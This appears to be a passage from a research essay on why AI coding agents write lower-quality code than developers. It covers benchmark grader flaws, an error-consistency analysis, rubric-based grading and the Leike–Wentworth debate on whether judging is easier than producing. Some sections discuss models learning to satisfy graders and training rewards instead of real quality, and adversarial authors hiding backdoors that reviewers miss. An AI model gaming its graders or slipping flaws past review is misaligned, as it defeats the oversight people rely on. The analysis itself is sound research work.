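When asked, agents matched or slightly exceeded the developers on several kinds of improvement. The most interesting is error handling, because it is linked with failed follow-on changes. The error-handling rules cover only some faults, such as code that catches every error and discards it. Still, the result suggests that agents can improve at least some error handling when asked.

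All eight configurations did slightly worse than the developers on logic. Codex's shortfall of 0.2 points amounts to roughly one rule in every 36 tasks, and Claude Code's shortfall of 0.8 points to one in every nine.

A larger problem is that the agents often changed what the code did. Even for Claude Code, which had the best record, only 70.0% of valid outputs passed the checks that the program still behaved as before. Xue and colleagues scored only the outputs that passed, so the agents' averages leave out their worst work, while the developers' averages include every task. Agents seem to know what better code looks like by these rules, but they cannot reliably write it without changing the program's behaviour. That failure looks like a lack of skill, since the descriptions asked them to preserve behaviour.

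The same experiment also shows why failing to elicit an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it. GPT-4.1 passed the behaviour checks 66.3% of the time in Aider but only 4.8% of the time in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold. Anyone who had tried only mini-SWE-agent would have concluded that the model could hardly do these tasks.

The evidence on revision is thinner. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* is a developer's account of working with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in Codex. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines of code in half an hour, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. It sometimes failed completely to make a simplification. On a hard design problem, though, GPT-5.6 at its most powerful setting produced a good design after the developer asked it to look hard at the problem. This is one person's experience, but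 it suggests that agents sometimes lack the skill to write better code and sometimes have the skill but don't use it until asked.

Instructions recover some of the missing quality in most of these experiments, as they did in SlopCodeBench, but they don't recover all of it in any of them.

### Consistent and random failures

Repeating the same task many times can also help identify the cause. A fault that appears in nearly every attempt is probably a settled feature of how the model works, whereas one that appears only sometimes may be a lapse. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this difference, to find out whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently.

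They ran each model 30 times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recorded which unit tests passed each time. Let p be the share of runs in which a particular test passes. The average error on that test is 1 − p, and it splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part, squared bias, is the systematic error, and the second part, variance, is the random error. A test that fails in every run has only systematic error. Hägele and colleagues calculate the random share for a set of tests by adding up the random parts and dividing by the total error.

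Suppose two agents each pass half of a benchmark's tests on average. The first always passes the same half, so the random share of its error is 0. The second passes each test in half of its runs, so its systematic and random errors are both 0.25 per test and the random share is 50%. Rerunning may fix a failure by the second agent but never one by the first.

For a single test, the random share equals p, so if a test passes in 90% of runs, 90% of its error counts as random. The random share therefore measures how a model's failures are spread out, not how many there are. One of the paper's authors later commented on a critical post that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than "coherence" for what they studied.

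The random share was higher on tasks where the models took more actions. This could be because harder tasks produce more random errors, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median for that task had a higher random share than shorter runs, even though both groups scored about the same. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were current in the summer of 2025.

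The length of a run may not cause the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, on the paper's multiple-choice questions, long chains of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answers than short ones can. Similarly, in a long coding attempt, the agent may have found several workable approaches. The set-up could also add some variation, because a run that reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour counted as having fixed nothing.

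Nobody in the study judged code quality, so applying the split to poor patches is an extrapolation. A researcher could run an agent 30 times on the LOG_WARNING task. If it writes the single call in 27 runs and the mixed version in three, it has the skill and usually uses it, so the problem is reliability. Generating several patches and choosing the best would mostly solve that. If it writes the mixed version all 30 times, choosing among its patches does not help, and the cause could be a learned preference or a missing skill. Lu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the mixed version consistently, which is closer to the 30-out-of-30 case.

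An even mixture of the two versions is harder to interpret. If both pass the tests equally often, a model trained on test results might write the single call half the time because training has not favoured either one. Its failures would look random even though they came from the neglect that the alignment reading describes. Random failures are therefore stronger evidence against a missing skill than against the alignment reading.

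The existing benchmarks provide only hints about which pattern is more common. The 17 configurations that copied the add function suggest a habit shared across models, but they don't show whether one model would repeat it from run to run. In SWE-NFI, the average improvement barely changed over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points for Codex, Claude Code and the Aider configurations, but averaging hides most of the variation on individual tasks. If the score on each task varied independently by 4 points from run to run, the average over 120 tasks would still vary by less than 0.4. SWE-CC could be more informative, because 231 of its tasks come from Django and fall under the same 78 rules. If an agent broke a rule in almost every Django task where it applied, that would suggest a settled habit or a missing skill, while occasional violations would suggest lapses.

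Hägele and colleagues also divide the systematic part into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe the second was negligible in their experiments, where the target was passing the unit tests. They worry that if training objectives are badly specified, this second deviation would come to dominate as more capable models eliminate the other errors. For code quality, where passing the tests is only part of what users want, this is close to the alignment reading's prediction that the gap will persist. However, they raise this possibility in their discussion and did not measure it.

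### Weak skill or misplaced priority

Suppose an agent has read a rule and could easily follow it, but still breaks it in almost every run. One could call this either a lack of skill, because the model is bad at keeping track of many rules while it fixes a bug, or a misplaced priority, because training has taught it to attend to whatever affects the tests and neglect the rest.

A similar dispute arose over the Hot Mess analysis. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that systematic error from a lack of ability is not the same as systematic error from a lack of propensity, or inclination to behave in a certain way. One of the paper's authors replied that a lack of ability could cause an observed propensity. Both points apply to code. A model that has difficulty keeping functions small will tend to write large ones, which will look like a preference to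 someone who sees only its output.

Some experiments could still help show whether an agent cannot follow a rule or gives it too little weight. The simplest is to stress the rule's importance without explaining it further, for instance by telling the agent that the maintainer will reject any patch that breaks it. This gives the agent no new skill or information about how to comply, so if compliance rises sharply, the agent could already follow the rule and had been giving it too little weight.

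Another way to distinguish a misplaced priority from weak skill is to vary whether following a rule makes the tests harder to pass. For example, an agent could be given a rule against suppressing errors and two tasks in which the rule is equally easy to follow. In one, following the rule has no effect on the tests. In the other, suppressing an error is the quickest way to make them pass. If the cause is a misplaced priority, the agent should break the rule mainly in the second task. If the cause is weak skill, violations should instead increase with the number of files the agent has to consult, whether or not breaking the rule helps it pass the tests.

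Another useful test would be to ask a fresh copy of the model to check the patch against the rule. If it reliably finds and corrects the violation, the model can recognise and fix the fault, though it may still be unable to do so in the middle of a long task.

The hardest case is an agent that follows a rule given on its own but breaks the same rule when it is one of eighty. The agent may be unable to keep track of that many rules, or it may give each rule less weight as the list grows. A researcher could test which by emphasising one of the eighty and checking whether the agent still follows the other 79 as well as before. If it now follows the emphasised rule but breaks more of the others, it probably can't keep track of them all. If it follows the emphasised rule and does no worse on the others, it was able to follow more rules than it did at first.

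## Whether better graders remove the gap

The experiments on what agents can do, and what they do unprompted, depend on graders, and many of those graders are rough. The skill-and-measurement reading expects better graders to close much of the quality gap. Whether they can depends on which of three defects a grader has:

- It gives the wrong verdict on the thing it claims to measure, as when a test of a program's behaviour fails a patch that behaves correctly.
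- It leaves out a quality that a reader could see in the patch, such as duplicated code.
- It cannot register a consequence that has not happened yet, such as the trouble the mixed LOG_WARNING version would cause if somebody redirected the warnings.

Benchmark designers know how to reduce wrong verdicts, at some expense, and have begun to grade qualities that tests leave out. The later consequences of code are harder to grade, because they haven't happened when the grader runs and can only be predicted.

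### Tests that give the wrong verdict

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) reports that the audit found some tests that enforce details of the original fix and others that check for functions the problem statement never mentions. The flawed problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 problems outside the audit may include more.

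The human fix can even contradict its own description. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jansson, a C library. One function counts the elements of an object and, according to its description, should return 0 if the input is not an object, but the human version returned −1. Three language models produced versions written to return 0, although these had other faults and did not compile. A test based on what the human version does would fail a patch for following the description.

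OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but it also takes its tests from past commits. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts wrote each task's requirements and checked that the tests were relevant and gave stable results. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. The most common fault was again hidden tests that were stricter than the task, according to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken*. Faros AI, the software company where Gerek and colleagues work, had earlier found the same problem while checking its own model-based grader, when some patches that failed the tests but scored highly with the grader turned out to be valid solutions that differed from the official fix.

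Tests that reject correct code make agents look worse than they are, and can also favour a model that has seen the answer. Kadam reports that the leading system had solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, leaving 15 failures. It must therefore have solved at least 67 of the roughly 82 problems with flawed tests. To pass those tests, a system may have to match details that the task does not specify. It can sometimes do this by making a conventional choice or a lucky guess, but also by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

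DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, uses no inherited tests. According to Epoch AI, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects, and each task has a hand-written program that checks observable behaviour instead of a particular implementation. Datacurve ran agents on a sample of tasks from DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, and had a separate language model judge whether each attempt had solved the task. Its judgements differed from 1.4% of DeepSWE's verdicts and 32.4% of SWE-bench Pro's. Datacurve puts SWE-bench Pro's errors at about 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. The exact ratio between the benchmarks deserves caution, because Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's and the judge could be wrong too, but OpenAI's separate audit points in the same direction.

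Correcting these verdicts would probably widen the quality gap. If Datacurve's figures are shares of all runs, the graders wrongly passed about 8 patches and wrongly failed about 25 in every 100 runs. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the pass rate by 17 points, and the gap would grow by the same amount if maintainers accepted as many patches as before. Correcting only the wrong passes would narrow the gap by 8 points, a third of the 24-point gap that METR measured, though METR used a different benchmark.

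Correct solutions that fail the tests may matter less for METR's result, since its maintainers found hardly any. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked whether tests had wrongly rejected solutions that agents actually wrote, and most of those solutions were wrong anyway.

Hand-written graders take a lot of skilled labour, but software can do part of the work. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SessionFarmer, a system that turns records of developers working with agents into benchmark tasks. It writes tests for each task and checks that they fail versions of the code deliberately written to break a requirement. It also runs the tests on a solution from an agent that has not seen them, in case they reject a valid alternative. These checks raised balanced accuracy (the average of the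 share of good patches that pass and the share of bad ones that fail) by 7 to 9 percentage points.

### How FrontierCode grades what tests leave out

FrontierCode's grader would reject the mixed LOG_WARNING version, which even a flawless test of current output would pass. Lu and colleagues built the benchmark at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, trains models of its own and so has a commercial interest in how agents compare. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are short, and the agent has to infer much of what the maintainer wants from the code base, as a human contributor would. The grader combines five kinds of check:

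- Hidden tests check the behaviour. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and error messages in the agent's code, so that a valid solution does not fail for superficial reasons.
- Commands run the project's build, style checks and existing tests.
- The agent's own tests run on the old code, where they have to fail. A test that passes on the old code has not captured the problem.
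- Scope limits restrict which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that the edits stay within, say, a single function.
- A language model reads the patch and judges it against written criteria for design, readability and the project's conventions.

The check on the agent's own tests is objective and easy to run, but it is also easy to satisfy. In the LOG_WARNING task, a test that called the new helper without checking anything would fail on the old code, because the helper did not exist there. That failure would satisfy the check even though the test doesn't verify where the warnings go, so another criterion would have to catch the weak test.

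Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on, or a non-blocker, which affects the score but would not stop a merge. If a patch fails any blocker, its score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric has two blockers with a weight of 3 each and four non-blockers with a weight of 1 each. A patch that meets both blockers and two non-blockers scores 8/10. A patch that meets everything except one blocker scores 0, even though the criteria it meets have 7/10 of the total weight.

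An average score is therefore different from a merge rate. A score of 14% could mean that 14% of the patches cleared every blocker with a perfect score, or that 20% cleared them and averaged 70%. Since blockers cover both behaviour and quality, the score also doesn't show how many patches worked but were poorly written, which is what the quality gap measures.

Lu and colleagues check the rubrics for mistakes in several ways. Each task's writer tries to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails, and also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. Cognition's launch post reports an 81% improvement but describes it in two different ways, once as a lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro and elsewhere as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. The post includes no comparison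 between the scores and maintainers' decisions in a blind review like METR's, which would be the most direct check.

A static analyser, which checks code without running it, can find some faults without a rubric or a maintainer. Chong and colleagues ran one on three models' versions of 212 small changes to C projects. For each model, it found 9 to 18 null pointer dereferences, which can crash a program, and 9 to 72 unsafe type conversions in the code that compiled. The models were GPT-4o and two small open ones, so the counts are weak evidence about current agents. A static analyser also can't check whether a function belongs where the agent put it.

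### What rising FrontierCode scores would mean

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest (the Main set) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest, about twice GPT-5.5's 6.3%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 16% on Main. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported results from its best level, which somewhat inflates every model's score.

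Two revisions followed. Epoch AI explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution. Version 2.0, released in late October, has larger tasks, draws them from more projects and applies stricter criteria. The original developers' solutions to its tasks change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The table gives scores on both versions from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with the difference in percentage points.

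| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

Opus 4.8's 34.3% in June and Opus 5.5's 54.6% come from different versions of the benchmark, and possibly from different sets of tasks, so the difference does not show that code quality improved by 20 points in a few months. The drop from version 1.1 to version 2.0 does not mean that models got worse, either, because both columns describe the same models.

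Even a real rise within one version could have several causes. Agents might write better code in general, or solve more of the tasks correctly and so clear more blockers. They might also have learned what such rubrics reward. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so models can't easily memorise the answers, but a company can still train on similar rubrics written for other tasks.

The change of version gives a hint about this last possibility. The six models scored within 8 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores spread over almost 22 points on version 2.0. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell the most, from third place to last, as one would expect if it had adapted to the earlier style of task and its skill did not carry over. Cognition used quality rubrics to train an earlier model, SWE-1.5. But the new tasks are also larger, and a model that handles short changes well may struggle with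 long ones. Separating the two explanations would require new tasks of the old size, with criteria from maintainers who had no part in the original benchmark. The result does not suggest that Cognition designed the new version to favour its own model.

Based on its experience with Devin, Cognition says models still have difficulty inferring what users want and anticipating the long-term consequences of their own changes.

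### How far to trust a rubric that a model applies

FrontierCode relies on scarce experts to write its rubrics. If language models could also write the criteria they apply, developers could grade far more patches, including ones for projects without usable tests.

Gerek and colleagues tested such a method. An agent explores the project as it stood before the change and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A second model then sees only the task, the patch and the criteria, without the weights, and marks each criterion. The score is the weighted share that the patch meets, with no blockers. The target number of criteria depends on L, the number of lines changed in the original fix:

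N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

The rubric for a 17-line fix, about the average size in METR's March study, has 9 criteria. The median cost was 25 cents to write a rubric and half a cent to grade a patch.

The researchers compared the rubric scores with test results for 7,291 patches from fifteen systems on SWE-bench Verified. When one patch passed a task's tests and another failed them, the passing patch had the higher score about 83% of the time (a mean AUROC of 0.826, where 0.5 is chance). This is good agreement for a method that runs no code. But the method missed some defects that stop the code from working, so the scores complement tests but are a poor replacement for them where tests exist.

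Agreement with tests cannot show whether the rubric measures what the tests leave out. To measure the quality gap, a rubric must distinguish mergeable patches from unmergeable ones when both pass, and this validation has no labels for mergeability. A rubric that was good at spotting untidy code might agree less with the tests, because it would mark down untidy patches that pass. The method also gave higher scores to passing patches that resembled the original fix, so it may share some of the tests' bias against valid alternatives.

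SessionFarmer grades quality separately from behaviour. A language model scores each patch three times for clarity, design and fit with the project, giving 0 for a fault that should block a merge, 1 for acceptable work and 2 for good work. To pass, a patch needs a median total of at least 3 out of 6 and no more than one 0 in any category. A patch that gets 2, 2 and 0 every time fails despite its total of 4, because it has three zeros in one category. Repeating the scoring protects against a single mistaken score, but not against an error the model makes every time.

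The system also drops a task if the developers' own code fails the quality check. This keeps out unreasonable rubrics, but the developers wrote that code with agents, so the standard may include some of the agents' habits. When the original developers audited a sample of the company tasks, they endorsed over 94% of the rubrics. They judged whether the criteria were sensible, not whether the model applies them correctly.

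### A strict verifier with little to verify

Accurate checking is of limited use if the criteria leave out what matters. Formal verification is an extreme example because it is much stricter than tests or rubrics. A verifier tries to prove that a program meets its written specification for every possible input, instead of running it on a few.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what such proofs covered. They reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and software then translates it into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's 1,640 attempts at HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

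In Dafny, programmers use an "ensures" clause to state what a result must satisfy. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no such clause, so the verifier had proved only more basic properties, such as that the program always finishes. Only 1.9%, or about 31 programs, had a clause that referred to a definition in the specification.

Vempaty and colleagues point out that a specification without a reference is not necessarily empty, because a clause can also state the requirement directly. Another 3.4% of the programs had a clause without a reference, and some of those clauses may have been meaningful. The original method also included no request for such clauses and instead supplied example checks that run later. Reporting the 99.1% as a rate of correct programs would be a mistake.

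A clause that does refer to the specification can still require too little. This simplified example follows one in the paper, where the program should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

The specification requires only that the result is not negative, so the verifier accepts a program that always returns 0, which is wrong for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues built a system to require the reference, but 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests.

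These are correctness failures on short problems, so they aren't evidence about maintainability in particular, but a rubric can fail in the same way. If the maintainer of the jsonschema project had not thought to require the single call, a model could have applied every other criterion correctly and still given the mixed version full marks.

### Predicting a consequence or waiting for it

The single-call requirement is in the rubric because a maintainer predicted that somebody might redirect the warnings. Whether it deserves to be a blocker depends on how likely that is. Let F be the cost of fixing the patch now, K the extra cost later if someone makes the change that exposes the flaw, and π the probability that someone does. Fixing it now is worthwhile if

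πK > F.

If the fix takes five minutes and the later trouble would take an hour, the blocker is justified when the probability of that trouble, π, is above 1/12, or about 8%. Rubrics rarely state such probabilities, and a grader that ignores them will penalize some code for weaknesses that never cause trouble.

Prediction costs little once someone has written the criteria. Paying a maintainer to write them is expensive, but a model can write a rubric for cents. Nobody knows how well the criteria predict later problems. Judging by the experiments on follow-on issues, a rubric full of complaints about complexity might satisfy reviewers but predict little.

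The alternative is to wait for the consequence or bring it about with follow-on tasks, which count a flaw only if they happen to expose it. If a fraction π of plausible follow-on tasks would expose a flaw, the chance that at least one of k tasks does so is

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

If each follow-on task has a 5% chance of exposing the flaw (π = 5%), ten tasks would expose it 40% of the time, and 45 tasks would expose it 90% of the time. In early runs of SlopCodeBench, each checkpoint cost between about $1.50 and $4.60. At $3 a task, 45 follow-on tasks would cost $135 for one patch, while a model grading with a rubric would cost half a cent. Small follow-on tasks would cost less, but the grader would have to repeat them because the result of a single run is noisy.

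Waiting for people to make the changes avoids most of that expense but takes months. Claude Opus 4.8 led FrontierCode in June 2026 and Opus 5.5 in October, so by the time a 90-day record was complete, developers might have switched to another model.

Developers could combine rubrics with follow-on tasks by running the tasks on a sample of patches, finding which visible features are associated with later failures, and giving those features more weight in the rubric. The evidence for this approach is still limited, since the features tested in CodeThread only weakly predicted later failures.

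### Repairing the benchmark and repairing the training signal

A grader that stops passing unacceptable patches narrows the measured gap, but maintainers still receive the same code. The code improves only if developers use the grader's judgements to choose between attempts, guide revisions or train the model.

Choosing between attempts is the simplest of these. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick the best of three patches, each from a different model, for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Its picks passed the tests on 78.2% of tasks. The three models averaged 76.1%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, so the verifier achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the average. The best single model passed 76.8%, seven fewer of the 500 tasks than the verifier's picks. These figures cover only passing tests, and choosing the cleaner patch could be easier or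 harder.

Kadam's review suggests that best-of-n, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-ranked one, is nonetheless hard to beat. Many of the studies it covers compare a technique that calls the model several times with a single attempt. Kadam instead compared each technique with best-of-n on the same budget, ranking the best-of-n answers mainly by how many faults an automatic analyser found. Of 66 prominent techniques tested on Gemma 4 31B, 51 did better than a single attempt on the quality they were meant to improve. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse.

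Best-of-n can only pick from what the model writes. If Claude Opus 4.8 produces the mixed LOG_WARNING version every time, no grader can find a better one among its attempts. Selecting from more attempts can also make the chosen code worse. For both Gemma models that Kadam tested, it passed fewer hidden tests as the number of attempts grew, presumably because the answers with the fewest reported faults were not always the ones that worked.

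Revision has a similar weakness. In one of Kadam's experiments, the model received the analyser's warnings and revised its code. This removed more warnings than best-of-n did, but a language model judge rated the code lower for all four models tested. The review found related problems in earlier work, including fixes that cleared the analyser's warnings but did not satisfy human reviewers.

Training against a rubric has the most potential because it can change what the model writes by default, as it did in the Xiaomi experiment. But the judge in that experiment used the same criteria as the training reward, so it could not detect bad habits that the criteria miss, or ones that the model learned because the criteria encourage them.

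Developers who train against rubrics like FrontierCode's therefore need a separate check, because the rubric scores will probably go up whether or not the code becomes easier to work with. Blind reviews by maintainers who did not write the criteria would show whether the patches had become more acceptable to people in general, and follow-on changes would show whether they had become easier to build on. If developers then add those checks to the training reward, they will need new ones.

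## The claim that judging code is easier than writing it

Rubrics, blind reviews and grading models all depend on recognising good code written by someone else. If that is much easier than writing good code, developers can use those judgements in training and expect the quality gap to close. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave a general version of the claim that judging is easier as one of his main reasons for thinking that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the claim, partly with examples from programming. They disagree partly because "easier" has at least three meanings here.

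### Leike's case for optimism

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives five reasons for optimism, one of which is that evaluation is easier than generation. Training an AI system to do work that people cannot do well themselves requires a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. If people can recognise good work that they could not have produced, they can supply that signal. Leike mainly has alignment research in mind, where AI systems would do most of the work and people would judge the results.

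He argues that the principle holds in many areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not have played in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. His figures for academic research come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

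Leike considers that a very high rate of agreement, but some of it is due to chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Real committees can also agree because they overlook the same flaws. The figures show that reviewing takes little effort and carries some information, but not that it is accurate.

In a talk on the same idea, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) uses code as his example. A language model writes a whole code base, which may contain subtle bugs that a person would have trouble finding. A second model then points to a line and gives an input for which that line does the wrong thing. The person only has to confirm the claim, which is much less work than searching for the bug. Leike wants to repeat this step in a process he calls recursive reward modelling. Assistants trained on tasks that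 people can judge would help people judge harder tasks, and those judgements would train the next assistants.

Leike acknowledges that the second model may not find every problem. When an audience member raised the case of a bug that takes a complicated test to demonstrate, Leike agreed that people might then need another assistant to check the test. His written version lists tasks for which the principle fails. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature.

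Leike also leaves open whether judging code is easier than writing it when the reviewer cannot run the code. A reviewer who suspects that a program contains malicious code cannot safely run it. Leike suggests that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

Leike's more recent statements keep the principle but limit where it applies. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he expects people to be able to read and understand what an automated researcher of roughly human ability is doing. He wrote on X that April that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate (Leike, 2026).

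### Three meanings of "easier"

A person who says that judging is easier than producing could mean any of these:

- **Less computation in the worst case.** A computer needs fewer steps to check an answer than to find one, even for the hardest problems of a given kind.
- **Less time per item.** A person typically takes less time to judge a piece of work than somebody took to produce it.
- **Fewer errors when the author is optimising to be approved.** Reviewing work that somebody has shaped to pass the review is more reliable than doing the work oneself.

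A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose a programmer spends a day writing a patch with a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, and a reviewer approves it after ten minutes. Judging the patch took far less time than writing it, but the reviewer would have been safer writing it themselves, because they wouldn't have added a backdoor by accident.

Formal verification, by contrast, may make judging code more reliable than writing it without saving any time. An author's persuasiveness has no effect on a proof checker, so a bad program cannot pass by looking good. But somebody first has to state in a formal language what the program should do, and Wentworth says that this takes at least as much work as writing the code.

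Leike's plan relies mainly on the third sense, because training on reviewers' approval makes the system optimise for approval, but many of his examples support only the second. Sport is a better example, since players try as hard as they can to win and a scoreboard is difficult to fool. In his example of nutritional supplements, by contrast, buyers cannot measure what is in a pill without laboratory equipment, so low-quality products often flood the market.

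### Wentworth's halting program

Wentworth's reply, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, starts with the first sense. NP is, roughly, the class of computing problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, as a completed sudoku can. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are slow to solve by any method, and people often cite this belief as a reason to think that checking is easier in general. Wentworth points out that a problem only belongs to NP if its solutions are easy to check, so the belief compares checking with solving only among problems where checking is easy.

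He then gives a problem where checking is harder than writing. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can just print one word and stop. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, so in the worst case checking is impossible.

People in the discussion under the post raised several objections:

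1. The comparison is lopsided. Wentworth compares writing one program of the author's choice with checking every possible program. Writing a list of all the programs that halt is impossible too.
2. A reviewer does not have to judge everything. Somebody who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The reviewer cannot tell whether it will ever stop, but can send it back and ask for a simpler one.
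3. The author can supply a proof. In computer science, checking usually means checking a proof that comes with the answer. A reviewer can ask for both the program and a proof that it halts, and refuse any proof that is too hard to follow.
4. Checking a "yes" answer never has to be harder than finding it. The checker can always ignore the supplied proof and run the method that found the answer.

The second and third objections are the most useful for code review, because maintainers already refuse patches they cannot follow and ask authors to explain or simplify them. The fourth is correct but of little help to reviewers. A reviewer can write their own patch and compare the two, but this saves no time, and two good patches may look quite different.

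The halting example therefore refutes the claim that checking is always easier, but it has little bearing on ordinary patches, most of which obviously halt. A better argument in the same discussion is that an adversarial author, trying to get work approved, will look for exactly the cases that the reviewer gets wrong, and asking for another attempt does not help if the reviewer never notices anything odd. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. If missing a flaw carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

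Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which compares his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He claims that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. He thinks people who delegate alignment research to AI will miss flaws in the same way, because they do not know what to look for.

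One commenter objected that Wentworth's examples show only that checking is not *easy*, while Leike's principle is that checking is *easier* than producing. Someone who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would still find it much harder to build a better one.

That is a fair reading of the principle, but a training signal has to be accurate as well as quick to produce. A reviewer who takes a hundredth of the author's time but cannot tell good patches from bad ones provides nothing to train on. A reliable review could still be useful even if it took as long as writing the patch, since developers might use it on a small sample.

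### Confirming one bug and ruling out all of them

Leike's code example concerns a reviewer who receives a specific claim about a bug. Somebody who wants to merge the code needs to know something else, namely that it has no serious bugs. In symbols, let P(x) be what a program does with input x, and S(x) what it should do. The two claims are then

there is an x for which P(x) ≠ S(x), and

for every x, P(x) = S(x).

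A reviewer can settle the first claim by running the program on a single input and looking at the result. The second claim covers every input. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion per second would take around 585 years. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the general point that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes his remark and disputes how people use it.

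Rice's theorem, which the programming newsletter Computer Things explains as a generalisation of the halting problem, implies that no tool can perfectly find bugs in all programs. Checks are still possible on particular programs, or on restricted kinds of program and input. A reviewer can sometimes rule out a whole class of bugs this way, for instance by seeing that a function has no loops and so cannot run for ever.

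Theory also lends some support to the other half of Leike's example, that checking a claim is easier than coming up with one. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the popular belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements somebody has supplied. Their result is about what computers can do in principle, and it compares two ways of examining a program, so it doesn't show whether either is easier than writing one.

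There is also some informal evidence about people. In the discussion of Wentworth's first post, a commenter described looking at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide bad behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out, and he asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm even then. Someone replied that nobody would expect to notice such examples, even if they were common. The commenter answered that people can look at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, anyone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

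A second model that points out bugs makes review easier, but it offers much less assurance when it finds nothing. Suppose a patch contains ten bugs and the model has an 80% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Another commenter asked what reviewers gain by fixing one reported bug after another when they want a good reason to believe that the code is right. Fixing those bugs does improve the code, which may be enough where a remaining bug would be easy to fix later.

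### Correctness and fit with future changes

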